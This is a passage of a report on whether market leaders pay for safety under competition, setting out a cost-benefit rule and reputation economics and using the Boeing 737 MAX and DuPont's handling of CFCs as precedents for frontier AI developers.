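# When market leaders pay for safety under competition: industrial precedents and what they imply for frontier AI developers

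## What does it mean for a market leader to pay for safety?

A firm that makes its product safer usually has to spend more on parts, take months for testing, accept lower performance, or lose sales to customers who will not wait. This report calls these sacrifices the safety cost. They hurt a firm most when rivals sell something similar without making them, because those rivals can charge less or reach buyers sooner. The same problem arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where a handful of companies compete to build the most capable systems. This report focuses on the market leader, meaning the firm with the largest market share or the most advanced product when it decides whether to bear the safety cost.

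A recurring claim in writing on AI is that a developer well ahead of its rivals can give up part of its lead to improve safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this claim in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described a race in which several projects are close to building a very powerful system and the first to finish gains a great deal. According to *Superintelligence 28*, Katja Grace's summary for an online reading group, Bostrom argued that every team in such a race may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning.

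Bostrom later explained, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), how a lead can make room for safety work. Suppose the work of making a system controllable takes six months and can only begin once the rest of the system is finished. In a tight race, a team that stops to do this work may lose its lead to someone less careful. The same can happen if safety makes the system worse, for example if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. With a large lead, Bostrom argued, "there might be enough slack" for the frontrunner to accept the handicap for a while and use the time to develop better controls or arrange global coordination. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*: "Every month of lead will matter for safety too."

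### Being able to pay and choosing to pay

Bostrom's argument is about a frontrunner's ability to pay for safety, which means having enough profit, cash or lead over rivals to bear the cost and stay in business. Willingness to pay means choosing to bear that cost, and a firm that is able to pay may still refuse.

Being unable to pay for safety is easy to confuse with refusing to, partly because firms describe refusal as inability. In a 2019 post, OpenAI said that even where every company would prefer to build safe systems, many "believe they can't afford to" because a competitor might get to market first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), the paper behind the post, treats this as a collective action problem, in which each company acts in its own interest and all of them underinvest in safety. That may well be right, but "can't afford"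 covers both a start-up that would go bankrupt during a six-month delay and a giant that would have a worse year. More cash or a longer lead would help the start-up but might not change the giant's decision.

Grace made a related point about Bostrom's race. If precautions were purely a cost, nobody would invest in them "regardless of competition". A team in the race has a reason to be careful only because it too loses if the system goes badly wrong. So a lack of rivals doesn't by itself explain why a leader would pay for safety; the leader must also gain something from it.

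### A rule for the decision

A simple inequality puts both sides together. A profit-seeking firm pays for a safeguard if

C + D < p × L / (1 + r)^t + B

where

- C is the safeguard's direct cost;
- D is the profit the firm loses to rivals that go without the safeguard;
- p is the chance that somebody (a court, a regulator, angry customers) holds the firm to account for leaving it out;
- L is what the firm loses if that happens;
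- t is the number of years until then;
- r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the firm marks down money that comes later;
- B is the profit on extra sales that visible safety brings in.

The left side is what the safeguard costs today. On the right, p × L is the expected loss the safeguard avoids, and dividing by (1 + r)^t converts that future loss into today's money. For simplicity, the rule assumes the safeguard removes the risk entirely.

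A hypothetical firm has C = 50, D = 150, p = 0.1, L = 3,000, t = 5, r = 10% and B = 0. Its expected loss is 300, which is worth about 186 today when discounted over five years at 10%. The safeguard costs 200, so the firm cuts it.

| Situation | Cost today | Benefit today | The firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals go without the safeguard; loss comes after 5 years | 200 | about 186 | cuts |
| A rule binds all rivals, so D = 0; loss comes after 5 years | 50 | about 186 | pays |
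| D = 0; loss comes after 30 years | 50 | about 17 | cuts |

In the top row, the firm narrowly decides against the safeguard. It would pay if the chance of a loss were 11% instead of 10%, or if buyers who like the safer product brought in 15 of extra profit. If a rule binds every rival, the firm clearly gains by paying, and would still pay for any loss due within about 18 years. If rivals are free to skip the safeguard, it pays only if the loss is due within about four years. In the bottom row, the firm cuts the safeguard even without competitive pressure, because a loss of 3,000 three decades away has little effect on its decision today.

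The inequality does not include the firm's wealth, so a rich firm and a poor one that face the same seven numbers make the same choice. Wealth matters only as a limit on what the firm can spend. If p were 0.2, the benefit would be about 373 and paying would make sense, but a firm with only 150 in the bank and no lender could not do it. Otherwise, a strong position matters only through its effect on the terms of the inequality. A technical lead should lower D, since customers have nowhere better to go during the delay. This is Bostrom's claim restated in terms of the rule, and it moves a leader from the top row of the table to the middle one, but it does not help in the bottom row. A large market share is less clearly useful, because a firm with more customers can also lose more of them.

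L covers only what the firm loses. Harm to people who are neither the firm nor its customers (external harm) counts toward L only to the extent that courts, regulators or public anger cause the firm to lose money over it. For example, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant gases that thinned the ozone layer, harmed people who had never bought from the firms that made them. A firm also cannot lose more than it is worth, so once its losses from a disaster reach that amount, harm to more people does not increase L.

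B has the opposite effect, and some readers of Bostrom thought the race model neglected it. Miles Brundage suggested, in a comment that Grace's post reprints, that if consumers prefer to buy from ethical companies, "better AI firms might invest a lot in safety" out of self-interest. He added that safety and capability may even support each other in products that people work with closely over a long time. One reader objected that attention should still go to the cases where incentives point the wrong way, since those are the ones that need changing. Both points can be true. Where B is large, the firm pays for safety and there is little to explain, so the hard cases mostly involve hidden safety, which buyers cannot judge before they use the product and sometimes cannot judge afterwards.

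All of these are the firm's own estimates at the time, and they can be badly wrong. The rule also describes a firm that cares only about profit. If a firm pays for safety when the calculation doesn't justify it, either its managers made different estimates or they wanted something besides money.

### Reputation and the value of having something to lose

Economic theory gives one strong reason to expect care from a profitable leader. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a firm will deliver the quality it promised if no court can enforce the promise. They chose assumptions that favour the market. Buyers cannot check quality before purchase, but they share information freely, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all its customers in the next period, at least for products whose quality must be taken on trust. They also assumed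 that managers do not value honesty for its own sake.

Even if every buyer learns when a firm has cheated, ordinary perfect competition does not keep quality high. The price just covers the cost of making the good product, so an honest firm earns nothing extra by staying in business. If it secretly switches to the cheap version and charges the old price, it profits for one period and loses a future that was worth nothing to it. Every firm therefore cheats, buyers expect it, and only the minimum quality sells. A price above cost can solve this by giving the firm a continuing stream of profit that it would forfeit by cheating. The firm stays honest as long as the present value of that stream exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler called the extra price "protection money" that consumers pay. They found that a high enough price usually exists. At a real interest rate of 5%,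 it does unless a cheating firm would raise its output by more than 20 times.

That profit attracts new firms. In Klein and Leffler's account, they compete it away by spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as a logo or an expensive sign, and this sunk money works like collateral. A market leader with a famous brand and high margins therefore has a large L, which makes the rule more likely to favour paying.

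How large does the margin have to be? Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived a schedule of prices for each level of quality, and the working-paper version, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, sets out the steps. A firm with a good name has two options. It can "milk" the name: cut quality to the legal or detectable minimum, collect the high price once, and leave. Or it can keep quality up and collect a smaller profit in every period for ever. Setting the two equal gives

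p(q) = c(q) + r × (c(q) − c(q₀))

Here p(q) is the price (not a probability) of a product of quality q, c(q) is what it costs to make, q₀ is the minimum quality, and r is the interest rate per period. The premium over cost equals one period's interest on the money a firm would save by cheating. If the careful version costs 100 to make, the careless one costs 80, and r is 10%, a price of 102 is enough to keep the firm from cheating.

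That is a small price for good behaviour, but it assumes that buyers discover the true quality after one period. If they take n periods, Shapiro's calculation replaces 1 + r with (1 + r)^n. With the same costs, a product that costs 100 to make must sell for about 112 if the lag is five periods. If the lag is 30 periods, it must sell for about 429, which few buyers will pay. If instead buyers notice true quality only one time in ten, the required price is 120. Shapiro's example of an attribute that is hard to detect even after purchase was safety features. An earlier article, *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982), concluded more generally that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality "only with a lag".

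Buyers who judge quality poorly still put some pressure on firms. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) models consumers who can judge a product only imperfectly, even after using it. High-quality firms still attract more customers in the model, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. But this mechanism depends on some customers being dissatisfied, and a defect that kills one user in a million leaves almost everyone content until the accident happens.

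Klein and Leffler identified two other ways the mechanism can fail. If buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales and the culprit bears only a fraction of the loss. And if everyone knows when a firm will stop trading, no premium can keep it honest in its last period. Buyers anticipate this and won't trust it then, which removes its reason to be honest in the period before, and so on back to the first. Uncertainty about the end date can rescue the arrangement. A race that one company expects to win outright is somewhat similar, since the winner may not need its old customers' good opinion afterwards.

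The theory deliberately leaves out governments, which makes it a reasonable starting point for AI, where most risk management is still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Shapiro's formula can still include a minimum standard. If q₀ is raised so that the worst product a firm can sell costs 90 instead of 80 to make, the premium halves from 2 to 1 because a firm gains less by cheating. However, buyers who wanted the cheaper version can no longer get it.

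### Monopoly and quality

Another line of theory implies that a monopolist won't necessarily be the most careful firm, even if profit makes firms careful. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a monopolist may supply more or less quality than would be best for society. The reason has to do with which customers the firm considers.

A monopolist decides whether to improve its product by considering how much more it can charge without losing the marginal buyer, who was only just willing to buy. A planner seeking the greatest total benefit would consider what the improvement is worth to buyers on average. Suppose a safeguard adds 10 to the cost of each unit. If the marginal buyer values it at 4 and the average buyer at 15, the monopolist leaves it out, although customers as a group would have paid for it. If the marginal buyer values it at 15 and the average buyer at 6, the monopolist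 includes it, and most customers pay for something they did not much want. Neither valuation includes harm to people who don't buy the product, so a monopolist and its customers can agree on a product that is dangerous to everyone else.

Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum (2019), in *Quality Overprovision in Cable Television Markets*, measured this for American cable companies between 1997 and 2006, most of which had little local competition until satellite television arrived. Using almost 12,000 yearly observations of cable systems, the researchers estimated what households would pay and what channels cost, then simulated what a planner maximizing social welfare would choose. Quality was 23% to 55% above the social optimum, and prices were 33% to 74% above it. When the researchers removed the satellite companies from the simulation, the cable companies set quality below the optimum. They explain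 that a monopolist whose customers can only switch to something worse gains by lowering the quality of its cheap packages, because viewers who value television more then buy the expensive ones, whereas a high-end rival removes that incentive.

So in this market competition pushed quality up, even past the point that was good for customers. This may be only weak evidence about safety, because Crawford and colleagues measured quality as a weighted count of channels, which any subscriber can see, and no third party suffers if a package has too few of them. The finding fits a market where B is large. Rivals who compete on visible quality may well underinvest in hidden quality, and a monopolist may neglect both.

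Theory therefore does not settle how leaders behave, so the remaining evidence is historical. Formal models of AI races add a prize for finishing first, but their results also depend on the numbers put in. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a UChicago News article, describes one such model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn.

### How far to trust case histories

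Safety failures are much better documented than safety successes. When an airliner such as Boeing's 737 MAX crashes, investigators, legislators and courts obtain thousands of internal documents. When a company delays a product by six months to fix a fault, then sells it without incident for twenty years, no one subpoenas its documents. This can badly bias a collection of famous cases. Suppose 100 market leaders face the same choice, and 80 pay for safety while 20 cut corners. Five of the 20 suffer a disaster, and historians write about all five, along with one of the careful firms. A reader of those six histories would conclude that leaders nearly always cut corners, although 80% of them paid for safety.

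The record is also distorted in the other direction. Companies advertise their prudence, so the careful firms that get into the record tend to be the ones that profited from being careful or had good publicists. A small firm that paid for safety, lost its customers and closed may leave no trace except in a trade magazine.

Motives are even harder to establish. Executives explain their decisions years later, often with a lawyer present or a reputation to protect, and they will remember a choice that was both principled and profitable as a principled one. Hindsight also inflates estimates of p. Warning signs look unmistakable after an accident, but the rule depends on the probability managers assigned to the accident beforehand, when they also faced dozens of other warnings that came to nothing.

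Some evidence is less affected by this. Budgets, memos and emails that predate the outcome show what managers believed at the time, although investigators choose which of them to quote. Comparing one firm's conduct before and after a rival appeared or a rule took effect holds much else constant. Statistical studies that count uneventful years as well as accidents avoid the worst of the selection bias, but they measure only the kinds of safety that somebody records.

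## Why did Boeing cut safety work when Airbus launched the A320neo?

Boeing's 737 MAX, a passenger jet, crashed twice within five months and killed 346 people. Its development left more documents from before the crashes than most business decisions leave from before their outcomes are known. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee obtained about 600,000 pages from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator that certifies aircraft.

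Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, and its tone is not neutral. In the press release *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), committee chair Peter DeFazio described Boeing as "under pressure to compete with Airbus and deliver profits for Wall Street". Boeing's lawyers disputed some of the findings, but several nonpartisan bodies reached similar technical conclusions, including the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an international panel of aviation regulators and the Indonesian investigators of the first crash. The staff's claims about motive need more caution, because they depend on which emails the staff chose to quote.

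### From a new aircraft to an old one

Boeing and the European manufacturer Airbus sell most of the world's large passenger jets. In 2011 Boeing was at best a joint leader in the market for single-aisle aircraft, where its 737 competed with the Airbus A320.

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, promising up to 15% better fuel efficiency from its new engines. Boeing at first played down the threat. On 14 January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran its airliner division, told employees he didn't think Boeing would put new engines on the 737, because it was hard to find a business case. He thought the right answer was probably a new small aircraft toward the end of the decade. Boeing had been considering such a design since 2005.

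American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, changed Boeing's plans. In the spring of 2011, according to a New York Times account that the committee relied on, American's chief executive phoned his counterpart at Boeing to warn that American was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. On 20 July American ordered 260 aircraft of the A320 family, 130 of them neos. It also pledged to buy 100 737s of the existing model and 100 of a re-engined version that Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing launched that version in August, with commitments from five customers for 496 aircraft.

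Re-engining the 737 was cheaper and faster than designing a new plane. Richard Aboulafia, an analyst at the Teal Group, estimated in July 2011 that re-engining would cost about $3 billion and a new design roughly $10 billion. These are an outsider's rough figures, but the gap is large enough that precision hardly matters. A new design would also have left Airbus as the only seller of a more efficient single-aisle jet for years.

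Manufacturers often put new engines on old aircraft, and an updated 737 could have been safe. But choosing to update the 737 tied Boeing to a 1960s airframe while it was trying to catch up with a rival. Boeing cut safety later, in how it handled the problems that followed.

Many former employees trace the trouble to 1997, when Boeing merged with a competitor, McDonnell Douglas. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". But the timing suggests that the merger is not a full explanation. The merged company had paid for one all-new aircraft, the 787 Dreamliner, and in January 2011, 14 years after the merger, it still preferred to build another. The American Airlines order was a more recent development.

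The 787 also partly supports the critics. Regulators grounded it in January 2013 after two battery fires, and the NTSB found flawed safety assumptions at Boeing and inadequate FAA oversight, much as the House committee later did for the MAX. Pressure from the A320neo can't explain that failure. So the merger may help explain how Boeing behaved under pressure, but it doesn't explain why Boeing reversed its plans within seven months.

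### How larger engines led to MCAS

Fuel-efficient jet engines are wide, and the 737 sits close to the ground. Boeing designed it when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand. The engines on the previous version, the 737 NG, cleared the ground by 17 inches, compared with 29 inches on Boeing's 757. The new version's larger engines did not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up.

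The engines' new position changed how the aircraft flew. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and if it gets too high, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, adding thrust at a high angle of attack pushed the nose up further, which made a stall more likely. In a tight turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, though the rules require a smooth response. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem.

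Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the aircraft's nose indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

Airbus re-engined its aircraft under the same rivalry and had no such accidents. The A320 dates from the 1980s and stands higher off the ground, so larger engines caused far fewer problems. Airbus also moved first and could set its own timetable. Competition alone therefore did not cause the MCAS crashes. Boeing was also behind, with an older design that cost more to modernize safely.

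MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much.

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them. If that sensor's reading was wrongly high, MCAS would push the nose down in level flight, and push it down again after the pilot corrected it. Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for the KC-46, its refuelling tanker for the US Air Force.

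| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors feeding MCAS | at least two | one at a time |
| Activations | one per event | repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | limited | up to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement |
| How a pilot stops it | pull back on the stick | carry out the procedure for a runaway stabilizer |

Angle-of-attack sensors break fairly often because they stick out of the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them. CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

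Some Boeing engineers recognized that a faulty sensor might make MCAS dangerous. In December 2015 one asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Another asked in June 2016 what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. That month a test pilot reported that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments. The engineers who met to discuss his report concluded that there was "no real requirement violation" and no need to redesign MCAS to handle false readings. The aircraft already had a second sensor, so the extra cost of using it would have been mostly software and testing.

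Boeing relied on pilots as the backup. It assumed they would treat a false activation as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they already knew, and respond within four seconds, the time given in FAA guidance. In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted the event in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA or its customers.

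The same documents give a typical reaction time of about four seconds, so the slow response may have been unusual. But a safety assessment has to allow for slow responses. The simulator tests were also easier than a real failure. The NTSB found that Boeing never tested how pilots would cope with the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off at the same time.

### Keeping pilots out of the simulator

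The FAA sorts the training pilots need to move between versions of an aircraft into five levels. Level A can be as simple as reading a bulletin, Level B allows lectures and computer courses, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted the MAX to require nothing above Level B. In July 2014, about two years before the FAA made even a provisional decision, Boeing announced that pilots of the previous version would not need a simulator course.

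In a December 2011 contract, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines, the MAX's first American customer, $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the old and new versions. It also agreed to reimburse training costs if the FAA required a simulator or more than 10 hours of training. The House committee put Boeing's total exposure at nearly $400 million, which seems to cover 34 aircraft already delivered, 246 on firm order and 115 that Southwest had an option to buy. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the $1 million payment would have taken roughly 7% to 8% of the profit on a Southwest jet.

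Simulator training would also have been a serious inconvenience for airlines. Even in January 2020, only 34 full-motion MAX simulators existed worldwide, and American had one for its 4,200 Boeing 737 pilots. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, warned managers in 2015 that a stricter training requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers. He may have overstated the danger of losing them to Airbus, because an airline that replaced its 737s with A320s would have had to train its pilots in simulators for an entirely different aircraft. A simulator requirement would have reduced the MAX's advantage with existing customers, but Airbus would not have gained an advantage with them.

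The training goal affected what Boeing told the regulator. In May 2013 a group of employees discussed how to describe MCAS and worried that if they emphasized it as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They planned to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorized to act on the agency's behalf approved the plan.

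Boeing denies having hidden MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly named the system to the FAA and called it new. The committee accepted that some communications did so, but could not say whether Boeing's later omissions were deliberate deception or poor judgement. The international panel found that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups within the FAA in fragments, which made the system's implications hard to recognize. The panel believed that the agency's technical staff would probably have demanded a closer review if they had known the details.

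Pilots knew even less. On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, and hours later Forkner asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the flight manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, later told Congress that the aim had been to avoid giving pilots more information than was useful. That principle has some merit for manuals, but the 2013 records include a different reason, a complaint that "every new buzzword" costs Boeing and the airlines money through changes to manuals and training.

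Boeing's goal of keeping MAX pilot training at Level B also counted against adding synthetic airspeed, a backup system already on the 787. The system estimates an aircraft's speed from other data when the usual instruments fail, and it could also help reveal a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. Some engineers wanted it on the MAX, but in February 2013 a technical pilot warned that making it standard would probably jeopardize Level B training. One engineer later alleged in an internal complaint that managers had rejected the idea three times because of cost and training. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, said he had not heard of the proposal until newspapers reported it. Synthetic airspeed might have helped the crew in the first crash, but the pilots in the second correctly diagnosed the sensor failure without it.

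The strongest defence of Boeing is that the aircraft complied with the rules. After the first crash, the FAA reviewed its certification of MCAS and found no noncompliance in a draft report of February 2019. The committee concluded instead that a system that approves such an aircraft is broken. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, so the company was largely checking its own work. The compliance finding is a reasonable defence against a charge of rule-breaking, but it doesn't show that Boeing took enough care. Boeing's own design requirements prohibited MCAS from interfering with recovery from a dive, but it did so in both crashes.

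### Could Boeing have afforded more?

Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019, according to the economist William Lazonick. He argued that these payments may have left too little money for safety testing and analysis. The $60.5 billion total is about six times Aboulafia's estimate of the cost of a new aircraft and roughly 150 times Boeing's exposure to Southwest.

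These figures do not prove that Boeing could easily have built a new aircraft in 2011. The payouts came later, and some of the cash came from selling 737s. Boeing was reportedly losing tens of millions of dollars on each 787, and by January 2015 those losses had passed $26 billion. More money also would not have made up for Airbus's years-long head start.

Boeing could clearly have afforded the smaller safety costs throughout the MAX's development, but it was unwilling to pay them. These were a second sensor input, a fuller manual and the penalties it would have owed Southwest if pilots needed simulator training.

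The committee's evidence doesn't show anyone at Boeing weighing the cost of a crash against the cost of training. Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, the MAX's chief engineer, both said they were largely unaware of the Southwest contract. Teal had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The managers seem to have treated p, the chance of being held to account in the decision rule, as close to zero, and the training goal gave their staff little reason to look for evidence that it was higher.

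Managers had incentives to move quickly. Leverkuhn had clocks installed in the conference room to count down to milestones such as the first flight. When the plane first flew in January 2016, Boeing rewarded Teal with restricted stock options. Any harm from a hidden defect would come years later and fall mostly on other people.

### The months between the crashes

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft fell into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

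Officials at Boeing and the FAA were inclined to blame the pilots, and some of the criticism of the airline was fair. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor the day before the crash, and investigators found that the photographs he offered as proof of the repair showed a different aircraft. MCAS had also activated wrongly on the previous flight, when a third pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain did not record that they had used the cutout switches, so the next crew did not have information that might have saved them.

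The captain of the crashed flight had more than 5,100 hours on 737s, so inexperience is a poor explanation. Under FAA guidance, manufacturers should not assume exceptional skill when they assess how pilots will handle a failure. The previous flight shows that a crew who knew what to do could survive, which supports requiring the training that Boeing had worked to avoid.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people, even with a warning to pilots already in force. The FAA assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. It expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying until then. Its warning reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabilizer but did not mention MCAS. The committee could not find out which senior FAA officials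 had seen the estimate.

The decision is easier to understand given the risk over the seven months until the fix. If an average of 350 aircraft flew during that time and the risk was proportional to the number flying, the FAA's figures imply about a 2% chance of another crash. That is a very high risk for a modern airliner, but it may not have felt like one to people who expected a fix within months.

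However, the 2% depends entirely on the one-in-100 assumption. By then investigators knew of two flights on which a bad sensor had set off MCAS, and one of them had crashed. If half of all crews failed instead of 1%, the expected number of crashes before July 2019 would be about one. Two flights are a tiny sample, but it was clear even at the time that expecting 99 in 100 crews to succeed was optimistic, especially to Boeing, which had its own test pilot's result.

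Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. In January 2019 it was still telling the FAA that it had been right to leave MCAS out of the manuals and that pilots needed only the lowest level of training for it.

On 10 March 2019 false sensor readings set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The aircraft crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, but there were again questions about the crew, because the first officer had only 207 and the captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator. The NTSB compared the two crashes with the Lion Air flight that landed safely and found that none of the three crews had reacted as Boeing had assumed.

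### What the crashes cost Boeing

Saving money on safety was a very bad investment for Boeing's shareholders. By January 2020 the crashes had cost the company nearly $19 billion, and the final cost was certainly higher because the MAX stayed grounded for another 10 months. Even the early figure is nearly twice the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft and almost 50 times what Boeing could have owed Southwest.

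But investors and airlines were slow to punish Boeing. Its shares rose from $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash to $440 nine days before the Ethiopian one, so investors had hardly reacted to the first disaster. Airlines mostly stayed too, and Boeing still had 4,559 MAX orders in June 2020, down from a peak of more than 5,000. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers leave a firm once they learn it has cheated on quality. But airlines had only one other large supplier, and leaving Boeing would have meant retraining their pilots.

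In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA's training evaluators. It agreed to postpone prosecution in return for about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner, the only individual charged. In 2024 the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The two sides settled in May 2025 on terms worth about $1.1 billion, without a conviction. The judge dismissed the charge that November over the objections of victims' families.

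### The MAX since the grounding

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly. Boeing had also reversed its position on training in January 2020, when it recommended that all MAX pilots train in a simulator.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 during its climb from Portland, Oregon, and eight people on board had minor injuries. The NTSB found that four bolts that should have held the plug were missing, and that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately, according to *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* (2026) in the trade magazine Airways.

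The door plug accident was a manufacturing failure and had nothing to do with MCAS. In 2018, when Boeing was trying to build 737s at a rate of 52 a month, Edward Pierson, a supervisor at the factory in Renton, Washington, had told the 737's general manager that exhausted workers and schedule pressure were putting quality at risk. By Pierson's account, when he said that the military would halt production over such problems, the manager replied, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Pierson's warning shows how the factory worked under pressure, but it came more than five years before the accident and doesn't prove what caused it.

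The FAA responded to the Alaska Airlines accident by capping MAX production at 38 a month. A cap costs a company money immediately, whereas the criminal case took almost five years to end. At Moody's earlier estimate of profit per aircraft, building 38 a month instead of 52 would reduce Boeing's profit by $168 million to $210 million a month. The cap cost Boeing at most that much, since the company sometimes struggled to build even 38.

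The agency raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025. In May 2026 Boeing said it had passed the review for 47, but in September Airways reported that output had not yet stabilized at that rate because the company couldn't build wings fast enough. Boeing still hopes to return to 52 next year, which would require the FAA to certify a new assembly line in Everett, Washington.

Boeing (2026) announced that the FAA certified the 737-10, the largest member of the MAX family, on 20 October 2026, after a programme that included nearly 1,000 test flights. The new model has an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which Congress required for the MAX family in December 2022 when it allowed Boeing to keep the 737's older style of cockpit alerts. Boeing expects to begin deliveries within months and advertises 365 nautical miles more range than competing aircraft without extra fuel tanks.

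## Why did DuPont stop making CFCs?

In March 1988 the American chemical company DuPont, the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), announced that it would stop making them, although no law yet required it to. Unlike Boeing's cuts, which had endangered people aboard its own aircraft, CFCs endangered everyone, including people who had never bought a refrigerator. They are therefore a good test of how a market leader treats external harm.

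Chemists at General Motors developed CFCs in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them under the name Freon. They replaced refrigerants such as ammonia that could poison people or catch fire. By the 1970s manufacturers also used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow foam insulation and clean electronic parts. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy that draws on help from company officials, reports that DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Large plants gave it lower costs than its rivals. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so producers mostly sold them near their plants.

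In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs might be destroying the ozone layer. The British scientist James Lovelock had already found that almost all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. The gases are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact, where they break down and release chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and can damage crops.

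This kind of harm has little weight in the decision rule. Nobody with skin cancer could have traced it to one company's gas, so L, the firm's own loss, was small, and the worst damage was decades away. D, the profit lost to rivals, was nearly all of DuPont's CFC profit, because other producers sold identical chemicals.

### A pledge, then a decade of resistance

DuPont responded in a New York Times advertisement on 30 June 1975 (text in the Greenpeace campaign paper *Du Pont*), saying it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed a health hazard. Meanwhile, it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science, and helped pay for an industry research programme of $3 million to $5 million. A spokesman warned that industries tied to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

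Some of DuPont's customers acted before the government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would remove CFCs from its aerosols, and other consumer brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Aerosol makers could switch cheaply because pump sprays and other propellants already existed. Congress legislated against CFC aerosols in 1977.

The aerosol ban was expensive for DuPont. Plants that had supplied the spray-can market were underused, and the overcapacity held CFC prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. European governments rejected the American approach, so producers there escaped the cost of a ban and went on selling to aerosol makers. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost 20% of the global market because of the ban. Since CFCs were expensive to ship, much of that loss was probably American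 demand that disappeared rather than customers who switched to European suppliers.

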